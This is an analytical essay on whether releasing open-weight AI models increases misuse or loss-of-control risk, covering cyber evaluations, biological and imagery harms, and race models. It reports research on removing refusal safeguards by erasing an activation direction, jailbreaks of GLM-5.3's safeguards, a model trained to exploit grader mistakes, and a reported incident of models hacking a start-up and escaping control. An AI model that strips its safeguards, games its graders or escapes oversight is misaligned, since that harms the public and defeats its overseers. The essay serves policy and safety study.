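Public code gives attackers and defenders the same material. Attackers have the simpler job because they need only one hole and one computer whose owner has not closed it. A published fix can even help them, since comparing the old code with the new shows where the hole was. But a defender who repairs a flaw removes it for everyone who installs the new version, and a program with most of its holes closed is harder to attack. AI therefore probably favours attackers while the backlog of unfixed flaws is growing, and could favour defenders later if maintainers get enough help to clear it. The 2026 figures show the backlog but no sign yet that it is shrinking.

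Closing the code would slow attackers but not stop them. Outsiders can study compiled programs, as Tesla's hackers did, and AI is making this easier. One commenter on cereblab's report used an AI coding tool to search the compiled version of Grok Build and confirmed that it contained the upload mechanism.

The main advantage of closed code is that its owner can search the source with AI while everyone else has only the compiled program. Microsoft, most of whose products are closed, fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the number, according to Krebs on Security. A rich company that searches its own code thoroughly may well fare better during this period than a public project with two overworked maintainers. VulnCheck's total can't be used to test this because it combines open and closed software.

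But that advantage depends on the owner wanting to fix the problem. Most security holes are accidents, and companies usually want to fix them. Grok Build's uploads were different, because somebody had written software to collect the files and turned it on by default. Searching harder for bugs internally would not have stopped the uploads, because the feature was working as designed. Outside scrutiny is most valuable for faults like this one, where the developer benefits from the behaviour and users bear the risk.

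### What researchers have learned from open weights

Since nobody can read weights the way they can read source code, outside researchers look for faults in a model by experiment. They can run only some of those experiments through a hosted service.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied how chat models decline harmful requests. They gave harmful and harmless instructions to 13 open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters and recorded each model's internal activity. This activity is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. The researchers found the direction from the average point for harmless requests to the average point for harmful ones. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when this direction was erased from their activity, and refused harmless ones when it was added.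 With hosted access, the researchers could have tested which requests a model refuses, but could not have seen or altered the direction.

That result shows developers that a safeguard can be surprisingly shallow even after considerable training. It also gives anyone with the weights an easy way to remove the safeguard, since the same erasure can be made permanent by editing the weights. This lends some support to Amodei's doubt about whether open weights help or hurt safeguards.

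Another line of work began with a closed model, GPT-4o. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to train it on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model then gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans. Hosted access was enough to discover the problem because OpenAI sold fine-tuning as well as the model's answers.

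Researchers needed the weights to learn what had changed inside the model. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect in Qwen2.5-14B, a Chinese open-weight model, with a very small modification. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that was associated with the bad answers. Removing it also suppressed the bad behaviour in other copies of the model fine-tuned on different harmful material. This suggests that several kinds of bad training can push a model towards a similar internal state, which a developer could monitor. The experiment used one fairly small model, so separate tests are needed to show whether frontier models work the same way.

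Marks and colleagues (2025) came closest to measuring how much access helps people investigate a model, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. At Anthropic, they trained a model to pursue a secret aim of exploiting mistakes made by the automated graders that score answers during training. If the graders overrated recipes containing chocolate, for example, the model would add chocolate where it did not belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth could only send the model text and read its answers, and failed to discover it.

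One team's failure is weak evidence, and the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights. The data helped them a great deal, and most open-weight releases leave it out. Anthropic also gave the teams this access without publishing the model. The study is therefore a good argument for giving auditors more access than a hosted service does, but a weaker one for letting everybody download the weights. Publication also lets researchers study a model without the developer's permission, even when the question is awkward.

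Developers cannot patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so most of the safety benefit of studying it goes to later models, including closed ones whose developers read the research.

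## How much does open release add to misuse?

A criminal who uses an open-weight model to break into a computer network might have managed it with an older model, a hosted one or ordinary hacking tools, so the break-in alone does not show that publishing the model did any harm. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for estimating a release's marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what would have happened anyway.

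### The six steps

The method comes from threat modelling, which security engineers use to plan defences. An analyst who follows it does six things:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, with what resources and how.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm people can already do without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws against distributing the material.
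4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those risks and defences.
5. Estimate how easily people could build new defences, including ones that use the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The second and third steps rule out many alarming examples. A model that repeats information from Wikipedia about a virus adds nothing, and a fraudulent email written by a model has to get past the same filters as one written by a person. The analyst can also compare an open release with a hosted version of the same model, but must then check how well the host's safeguards work.

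Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven earlier studies, which covered phishing emails, hacking, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, sexual images of people who had not consented, and child sexual abuse material. Six left out at least part of the analysis, so none of them was enough by itself to show that open models had increased the danger, although the omissions did not make them wrong.

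The method does not weigh a release's benefits against its harms, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or distribute open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. Even so, a critic of open release could use the same six steps, and the paper did find that open models were doing considerable harm in one kind of misuse.

### One release in two situations

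The numbers in this example are invented. Criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into small companies. A developer then publishes a model with which 6% of attempts succeed. Before the release, the success rate was 5.5% if the criminals already had a similar open model, or 1% if they had only older tools.

| Break-ins a year (invented numbers) | Criminals already have a similar model | Criminals have only older tools |
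|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 55 | 10 |
| After the release | 60 | 60 |
| Added by the release | 5 | 50 |
| Added if cheaper attacks also double the number of attempts | 65 | 110 |
| Added if attempts stay at 1,000 but defenders use the model to halve the success rate | −25 | 20 |

The model is identical in both columns, but it adds ten times as much harm where criminals had nothing like it. The fourth row shows that a model can add a lot of harm by making attacks cheap enough to attempt more often, even if each attack is not much more likely to succeed. In the last row, the release prevents break-ins in one situation and causes them in the other.

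Developers tend to compare a new model only with its newest rival, so they nearly always find a small marginal risk. If ten developers in turn each publish a model slightly better than the last, each can truthfully say that it added only five break-ins, as in the example above, but together they have added 50. Developers should therefore also compare a new model with what attackers had a year or two earlier.

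### Testing a model the way an attacker would use it

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get round its safeguards, as the US standards agency NIST (2026) noted when it assessed another open model. Tests of the two models' normal behaviour would therefore have revealed little about misuse.

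For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI staff act as attackers and train private versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they used tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a practice system. They then compared these versions with other open and closed models.

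The altered models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model from April 2025. OpenAI had already placed o3 below "High", a danger level in its safety framework, for both biology and hacking. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High either, even when trained with methods OpenAI considers the best in the field.

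This is a good design, since few criminals could train a model as well as OpenAI can. But OpenAI tested its own product against its own threshold, and attackers can keep improving a published model for years with better harnesses and new training methods. The result also depended on how little gpt-oss added to what was already public. On Epoch AI's general capability index, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141, while a Qwen model that China's Alibaba had released eleven days earlier scores about 146. OpenAI's finding gives no assurance about the stronger open models of late 2026.

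### How far open models trail closed ones

If a leading developer published its best model, the effect on misuse would depend on how soon attackers could have got something equally good elsewhere. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December, gives the newest estimate of that delay. It uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high.

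The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best closed model now scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November.

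Most other estimates of open models' lag behind the frontier are longer. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), run their own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for Epoch AI, both cover hacking.

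| Estimate | Open models | What it measures | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |

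The estimates differ partly because they cover different models and tests. Developers can also tune a model for well-known public tests, so an agency that uses private ones may find a longer delay. *How far behind are open models?* points out that luck could make the delay look longer than it is. The first model to pass a given score has often been lucky, and closed models may get more attempts because testers run more of them.

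The delay shows no clear sign of disappearing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. For hacking, however, AISI found that the delay had shrunk from 6–10 months through most of 2025.

If these figures hold, publishing a leading closed model would give attackers its abilities roughly three to seven months sooner than they would otherwise get them, while publishing an old model would give them almost nothing new. Musk has promised to open Grok 3. Even its successor, Grok 4, scores about 147 on Epoch AI's index, below the score of about 152 for Kimi K2.6, whose weights Moonshot released in April 2026. Misuse is therefore a poor reason to hold back Grok 3, and Musk has not cited it.

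The best open models need a lot of hardware, so attackers without a data centre have to wait longer for frontier capabilities. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year.

### Cyberattack

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little danger in one part of hacking, the automated search for software flaws. They knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model, and attackers had long had other tools for the job. They made three assumptions that look weaker now: defenders would keep better access to the best tools, defenders would invest in using them, and better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

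AISI uses a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2, which CAISI (2026) called probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026, reached step 11 on average.

A month later the two agencies tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American closed models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best of them finished six or seven times out of ten. The test network had no defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms, and it was deliberately built with a route through. The agencies concluded that Kimi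 K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had got it inside.

Kimi K3 was much weaker at the harder skill of turning a software flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench tests this skill on 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

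These comparisons probably understate how useful the open model is to a criminal. The agencies switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets versions with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

Open models can also cost attackers less. AISI estimated that a full-length run on the practice network cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model did not get as far, but it may be enough for someone attacking thousands of poorly protected companies.

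In August the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find software flaws. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reported that in Z.ai's own tests the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, and trailed only those two at exploiting them. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards.

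Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested those safeguards for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). Simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The paper concludes that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but that it could help defenders too. Anthropic sells a competing closed model and opposed the July statement on open weights, so it had an interest in this result. The percentages also matter less than they seem to, because a determined attacker with the weights does not need these techniques to get past the safeguards.

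Epoch AI's researchers have no competing model to sell, and their experiment comes closer to measuring added harm. Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser before users receive them in an update, so an attacker who can work out the flaw from the fix can briefly exploit it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could do this on its own for six recent Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A victim could have lost files and saved passwords just by loading a malicious page. Security specialists already knew about this weakness, and skilled people could exploit it by hand. An open model makes the attack affordable for people who lack the skill, with no host to notice what they are doing.

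#### What attackers have done

In a post of 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September 2026 in attacks that use AI. The attackers used agent harnesses that security testers had built to probe their clients' defences. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that these harnesses were widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Such resellers sell access to hosted models without the host's permission.

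The NCSC's wording partly supports both sides, because attackers use open models but can also get resold access to hosted ones. There seems to be no public count of how many attacks used each, which is the figure most needed to estimate marginal risk. If open models vanished, some attackers would switch to resold access and carry on, while others would lose their accounts when a host noticed them. Open release is therefore responsible only for the attacks that a host would have prevented.

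The agency also said that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and had gained no new capability. They worked faster, searched more thoroughly and paid less. As the invented example shows, cheaper attempts can add more break-ins than better ones, so supporters of open models would be mistaken to take this as evidence of low marginal risk. More comfortingly, the attacks are noisy and easy to detect, and ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly all of those the NCSC has seen.

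The timing of the rise in cyber attacks is weak evidence that open release adds to misuse. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. GLM-5.3's weights had come out only a few weeks earlier. Attacks rose later, which is consistent with the release having contributed, but Artex, the harness that now worries the NCSC most, was drawing attention in the same period, and the best closed models were also improving.

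Attacks attributed to "open-source AI" may not involve open weights, because open-source agent software can run a closed model. Axios mentions, for example, that researchers at the security firm Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but this does not show whether the agents used an open-weight model.

#### What defenders have done

Open models have helped defenders in ways that closed ones did not. When Hugging Face investigated a breach that involved OpenAI's models, safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests for help, so it used Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

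But defenders can also benefit from a strong model that stays closed. From April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues write that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had anything similar. That advantage lasted about five months. An open release gives small companies and foreign hospitals access that a selective programme may deny them, but attackers get access on the same day.

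The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes its target, while a hospital that lets an agent reconfigure its network risks shutting down its own wards. The last row of the invented table therefore looks too optimistic for the moment, since many defenders have the model but cannot yet use it freely.

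Open release probably adds to cyberattacks now, though nobody has measured by how much. It does so mainly by making familiar attacks easier to carry out and by removing the hosting company that could have stopped some of them.

### Biological harm

The evidence on biology comes almost entirely from tests. Kapoor and colleagues cited two 2024 studies in which a language model did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with having the internet. They added that information might not be the main obstacle. Someone who has read the instructions still has to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work.

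In 2025, OpenAI tested whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most of the tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledged that the release might add marginally to open models' biological capabilities. Comparing each new model only with existing open models can make every release in a long series look harmless, even if the small increases add up.

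Both pieces of evidence are old for this field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If open models trail closed ones by less than a year, some have probably reached a similar level since, with no host to apply those safeguards. This inference is based on general ability, and biology could be an exception. AISI warns against extending its results on hacking to other subjects.

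The absence of a known attack is only weak evidence that open release is safe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a man-made pandemic is 1 in 10,000 each year and that a release doubles it. The chance of getting through ten years without one falls only from 99.9% to 99.8%, so we could not infer from a decade without a pandemic that the risk had stayed the same. But if such a pandemic killed ten million people, the release would cause an average of 1,000 additional deaths a year. Defences would also come slowly, for the reasons Amodei gave about vaccines.

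Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves what it knows about viruses in the weights. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning this material by removing the relevant documents from the training data before pre-training. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Deep Ignorance* that such filtering builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models.

That would make filtering one of the few protections that still work after a model is published. But a user could supply the missing documents or connect the model to a search engine, so filtering should work best against people who would not know what to look for. It does nothing about models already public. It also suits biology better than hacking, because a developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful model, while a model that writes good software has necessarily learned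 much of what an attacker needs.

### Abusive imagery

The case against open release is strongest for sexual images made from photographs of real people without their consent. People made such images with Photoshop long before modern AI, and Kapoor and colleagues mention a Telegram bot that produced more than 100,000 of them with earlier techniques. Open image models made the problem considerably worse, because someone can fine-tune one to depict a particular person and share it for people with no skill to use. By early 2024 there had been several documented cases with identifiable victims.

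Defences against models that can generate non-consensual intimate images are weak. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can recall them, and better safeguards in future models will not change the old ones. Social networks can remove the images, and the non-profit StopNCII coordinates removals across several sites, but people can also spread them through anonymous or encrypted channels. Kapoor and colleagues thought it more practical to act against the distribution of the images and of models made specially to produce them.

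A closed service can cause the same kind of harm. In early 2026, users of Grok's image tool, which Musk's company runs on its own servers, made sexualised pictures of real people on a large scale. They did not need to download or fine-tune anything, and Grok is built into X, where an image can reach a large audience at once. The company had the means to prevent this but had not used them well enough. Kapoor and colleagues had warned against assuming that a model is safe because a company hosts it.

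The host later restricted the tool, though, which made further abuse through Grok harder but did not undo the harm to people whose pictures had already circulated. Nobody could have restricted an open model in this way. A carelessly run service may do more damage in a few weeks because it is so easy to use, but an open model can go on doing damage for years.

Capable open image models are already widely available, so one more of the same quality may now add little. This is another case of successive small steps, which here have already added up to a large harm. A new release could still make things worse if it produced convincing video, needed fewer photographs of the victim or ran on cheaper devices.

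### What each side would accept as proof

Neither side has published an exact test that would change its mind, but their arguments suggest one. Supporters of publishing want governments to restrict models only in response to demonstrated harms. For hacking, investigators would have to identify an open model in a set of traced attacks and show that the attackers could not have done as well with older tools or resold access. The NCSC's report does not provide this evidence, because it mentions cheap open models only in general terms, alongside resold access. The evidence on abusive imagery already meets most of the standard, which may be why few people defend that use of open models.

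The same standard works badly for biology, because the demonstration could be a pandemic. A supporter of publishing who takes that danger seriously would have to accept evidence from a controlled trial instead. Researchers could give one group of novices the internet and another the internet and an open model, then compare how far each got on a harmless substitute for the dangerous work.

People who favour withholding would accept a release if skilled testers, working without the safeguards, failed to get dangerous help from the model. The gpt-oss study is roughly the test they want, though they would prefer testers who do not work for the developer. Amodei has said that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, so he should be satisfied if a model convincingly passes. But the testers would also have to leave a wide margin for later improvements, since the developer cannot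 withdraw the weights when someone finds a better way to use them.

An experiment on hacking could produce evidence for either side. Researchers would have equally skilled teams attack copies of a network like AISI's. One team would use older tools, another a hosted model with its safeguards on, and a third the model that a developer proposes to publish. The researchers would also add human defenders, some with the new model and some without. A small difference between the attacking teams would support release. A large difference that the defenders could not offset would demonstrate harm, and the developer would find out before anyone else had a copy of the model.

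## Does openness make loss of control more or less likely?

Loss of control, unlike misuse, can happen without anyone intending harm. The effect of openness on it therefore depends on who builds the next systems, how carefully they build them, and whether anyone can stop one that goes wrong.

### How openness could raise the danger

If a developer publishes a model with subtly wrong aims and nobody notices for months, the developer cannot recall the copies, and some of the people running them will not hear or believe the warning. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its most advanced models had hacked a start-up and escaped human control during a security test, according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026). OpenAI could at least retrain those models or stop using them.

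This objection is strong against publishing a frontier model but weak against publishing an older one like Grok 3, because people could use newer and better systems to deal with an old model that resisted correction.

Published methods create a different danger, because they let more developers build powerful systems. If ten developers each judge whether such a system is safe enough to launch, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, even if the other nine are right to wait. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the term "unilateralist's curse" to this problem.

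Publishing can also take away the leading developer's lead, and with it the time to be careful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains this with a picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Safety research determines how capable a system the developer can handle safely, and general AI research determines how capable its systems are. When its systems are about to become more capable than it can safely handle, the developer has to hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) applies this to two competing firms. The firm that is behind always races, while the leader can pause until either safety research or its rival catches up. If the leader publishes its code, the rival catches up much sooner, which ends the pause.

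Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a related result about states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. When the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader. A release that helps it catch up removes that restraint.

### How openness could reduce it

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and openness lets more outsiders work on it. Outsiders also help develop more capable systems, so their involvement reduces the danger only if it helps safety work more than it helps other AI research. Bostrom thought it might, because safety benefits everyone, which gives outsiders and their funders comparatively more reason to work on it than a company's own staff, who are paid to improve the product. He added that the opposite could be true at an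 unusually public-spirited laboratory, where outsiders would dilute the concern for safety, though he noted that most laboratories will consider themselves unusually public-spirited whether or not they are.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that alignment researchers publish their plans, data, test software and model checkpoints from the start of a project, much as medical researchers register clinical trials. This is easy to accept for small models built for experiments. But a checkpoint is a saved set of weights, so applying the proposal to a frontier model would mean publishing weights that could not be recalled.

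Openness could also bring warnings sooner. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) reported that people in both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and even whether to train new ones. Keeping a model inside the company prevents misuse by the public but does little about loss of control, because the staff may still give it work and access to their computers. Outsiders then could not notice early signs of trouble.

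They could get those warnings without the weights if laboratories published test results and incident reports. In July 2026 Musk made a narrower proposal. He suggested that the leading companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security problems, and review one another's models before release, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. That would get warnings to the people best placed to act on them, but governments and independent researchers would have to trust competitors to report any dangers they found.

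Finally, Musk argued in 2015 that if several developers have comparable systems, one company's mistake or ambition need not decide what happens to everyone. This conflicts with the concern about preserving the leading developer's advantage, because the narrow gap that prevents a monopoly also makes it harder for the leader to pause.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known attempt to model this conflict mathematically. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

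The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. How much a losing team values another team's success depends on "enmity". At enmity 0, it values a rival's success as much as its own, and at enmity 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

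Suppose two teams know each other's capability, with enmity 1 and a capability gap of 0.1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can win by choosing one just under 0.4. That gives the follower almost a 40% chance of success, whereas letting the leader win is worth nothing to it, so it cuts its precautions. The leader has to cut its own in response. This continues until the leader's safety level falls to 0.1, where the follower could win only by taking no precautions at all, which would guarantee a disaster.

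At any other level of enmity *e*, if the leader's safety level is *s* and the gap is *g*, the follower gets about *s* − *g* by undercutting the leader and *s*(1 − *e*) by letting it win. These are equal when *s* = *g*/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of *g*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without being undercut, and the probability of disaster is 1 minus that level.

| | Large gap (0.8) | Small gap (0.1) |
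|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1 | Safety 0.8, disaster 20% | Safety 0.1, disaster 90% |
| Enmity 0.5 | Safety 1, disaster 0% | Safety 0.2, disaster 80% |

In the table, the gap in capability matters more than one might expect. Halving the enmity removes the danger when the gap is large, but hardly helps when the teams are almost level. The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure a real company's enmity or capability on these scales.

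Adding teams generally raises the risk of disaster, because the two most capable teams are then likely to be closer in capability. If every team knows the others' capabilities, enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2, the average probability of disaster is 42% with two teams and 67% with five.

### Knowing where a rival stands and having its code

Armstrong and colleagues also found that disaster becomes more likely as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. In the same two-team example, the probability of disaster is 42% if both capabilities are public, 33% if each team knows only its own, and zero if neither team knows its own or its rival's. Teams that know they are nearly level can see that a small cut in safety will decide the race.

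This result concerns revealing how capable a developer is, not publishing its code. Publishing test scores shows a rival how far behind it is without making it more capable, whereas publishing training code or weights does make it more capable. In the two-team model, if the leader's code reduced the gap from 0.8 to 0.1, the probability of disaster at enmity 1 would rise from 20% to 90%. Armstrong and colleagues did not work through that case, but it follows from their formula.

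The argument against publishing scores is also weaker than the one against publishing code. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that revealing capabilities makes competitors compete less if they are far apart and more if they are close. Public knowledge can also keep a team from cutting corners in the mistaken belief that it is behind. Today's leading developers are close together and customers can compare their released models, so keeping those models' scores secret would hide little. Secrecy could hide more about models that a company has not released.

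Sharing code could also reduce enmity between competitors. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technologies or discoveries for this purpose, and Bostrom expected developers to care less about winning if they were confident of sharing the benefits anyway. But in the example above, enmity would have to fall from 1 to 0.125 to offset the smaller gap, and sharing code is unlikely to reduce it that much. A leader might do better by sharing some technology with a rival that agrees to restraint in return, but a developer that publishes to the whole world has nothing left to offer in such a deal. *IAEA Solution* (2022) finds that these deals can work if the gap between the leader and the rival is the right size.

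### What the result depends on

The most important assumption in *Racing to the Precipice* is that precautions slow a team down by a fixed amount. If outside researchers halved the delay needed for the same safety, the leader could double its safety level with the same lead over its rivals. In the model's terms, this is the best argument for publishing safety research, which reduces the delay from precautions without necessarily helping a rival build a more capable system. Publishing a frontier model's weights both reduces that delay and helps rivals, so its overall effect depends on whether outsiders reduce the delay faster than competitors close the gap.

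The model also assumes that the winner takes everything, which exaggerates the pressure to race if several companies can sell AI side by side. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* instead gives each firm a continuing profit that rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Under some conditions, two firms that start level still race for ever, so the pressure does not come only from the winner taking everything.

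*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts every team equally. If it hurt mainly the team responsible, a follower would have less reason to cut its precautions, because it could wait for a careless leader to ruin itself. The assumption fits an AI system that nobody can stop, but not an accident that bankrupts one company.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) challenges the conclusion more directly. In its model, if all laboratories publish their capability findings immediately, the contest between them disappears and research slows to the pace they would have agreed on together, because a laboratory gains little by being first if it has to share each discovery right away. If they publish after a delay, part of the contest returns. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, keep the prize the same however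 much the teams share.

This is a good argument for a rule that binds every leading laboratory, but a much weaker one for a single company publishing while the others keep their secrets. No such rule exists, and secret discoveries would be hard to detect. The benefit of coordination also depends heavily on how dangerous fast development is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is assumed to be 75%, coordination lowers it by 69 percentage points. If it is assumed to be 25%, the reduction is 21 points.

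### How quickly published methods spread

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model trained to reason step by step before it answers, and a paper on how it had trained the model. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek's paper explained a four-stage process that used simple rules to reward the model for correct answers and the right format. DeepSeek avoided using a second AI model as the judge because R1 might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The paper also described two approaches that had failed, which saves other researchers from trying them.

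DeepSeek withheld its training data and many settings. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys attempts to fill in what was missing, including work by teams at ByteDance, Tencent, Xiaomi and several universities. According to *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025), Hugging Face set out to rebuild the whole process in public, and a group at the University of California, Berkeley, tried a cheap version on a small model.

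Some of these teams matched DeepSeek's own result. DeepSeek had used R1's answers to train a smaller model with 32 billion parameters, which scored 72.6% on a hard school mathematics contest. Two outside projects did the same with their own data and scored 72.7% and 73.0% with models of the same size. Another project reached 57.1% with only 817 training examples.

These results show that a good method can spread around the world in about three months, but they don't show that all these teams could have built R1. The teams mostly worked with much smaller models, started from weights that others had published, and often trained on R1's answers. Because they had DeepSeek's model as well as its paper, their success doesn't show what they could have done with the paper alone.

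Secrecy had not protected OpenAI's original lead for long either. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without publishing the training method, and DeepSeek's R1 performed comparably about four months later. Withholding a method may therefore delay the closest competitors by only a few months. Publication matters more for everyone further behind, who might otherwise have waited much longer for it.

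In the racing model, how safe the leader can be depends only on its lead over the second-place team. When a developer that is behind publishes its work, as DeepSeek did, it helps other followers and leaves that lead about the same. Most open-weight models near the frontier have come from followers, so they have probably done more to increase the number of capable developers than to shorten the leader's lead. If the leading company published its best code, its lead would shrink much more.

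### What laboratories have stopped publishing

In 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and competitors built their businesses on it. By February 2024 top AI companies were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and in some cases to stop publishing, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a DeepMind researcher from that report: "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now."

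DeepMind's six-month publication embargo is about as long as the lead that many closed models have over open ones, so it could protect much of that lead while still letting academics see the work eventually. Anyone worried about a close race should welcome that, even if DeepMind's motive was commercial. But Nolan (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the new rules also made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

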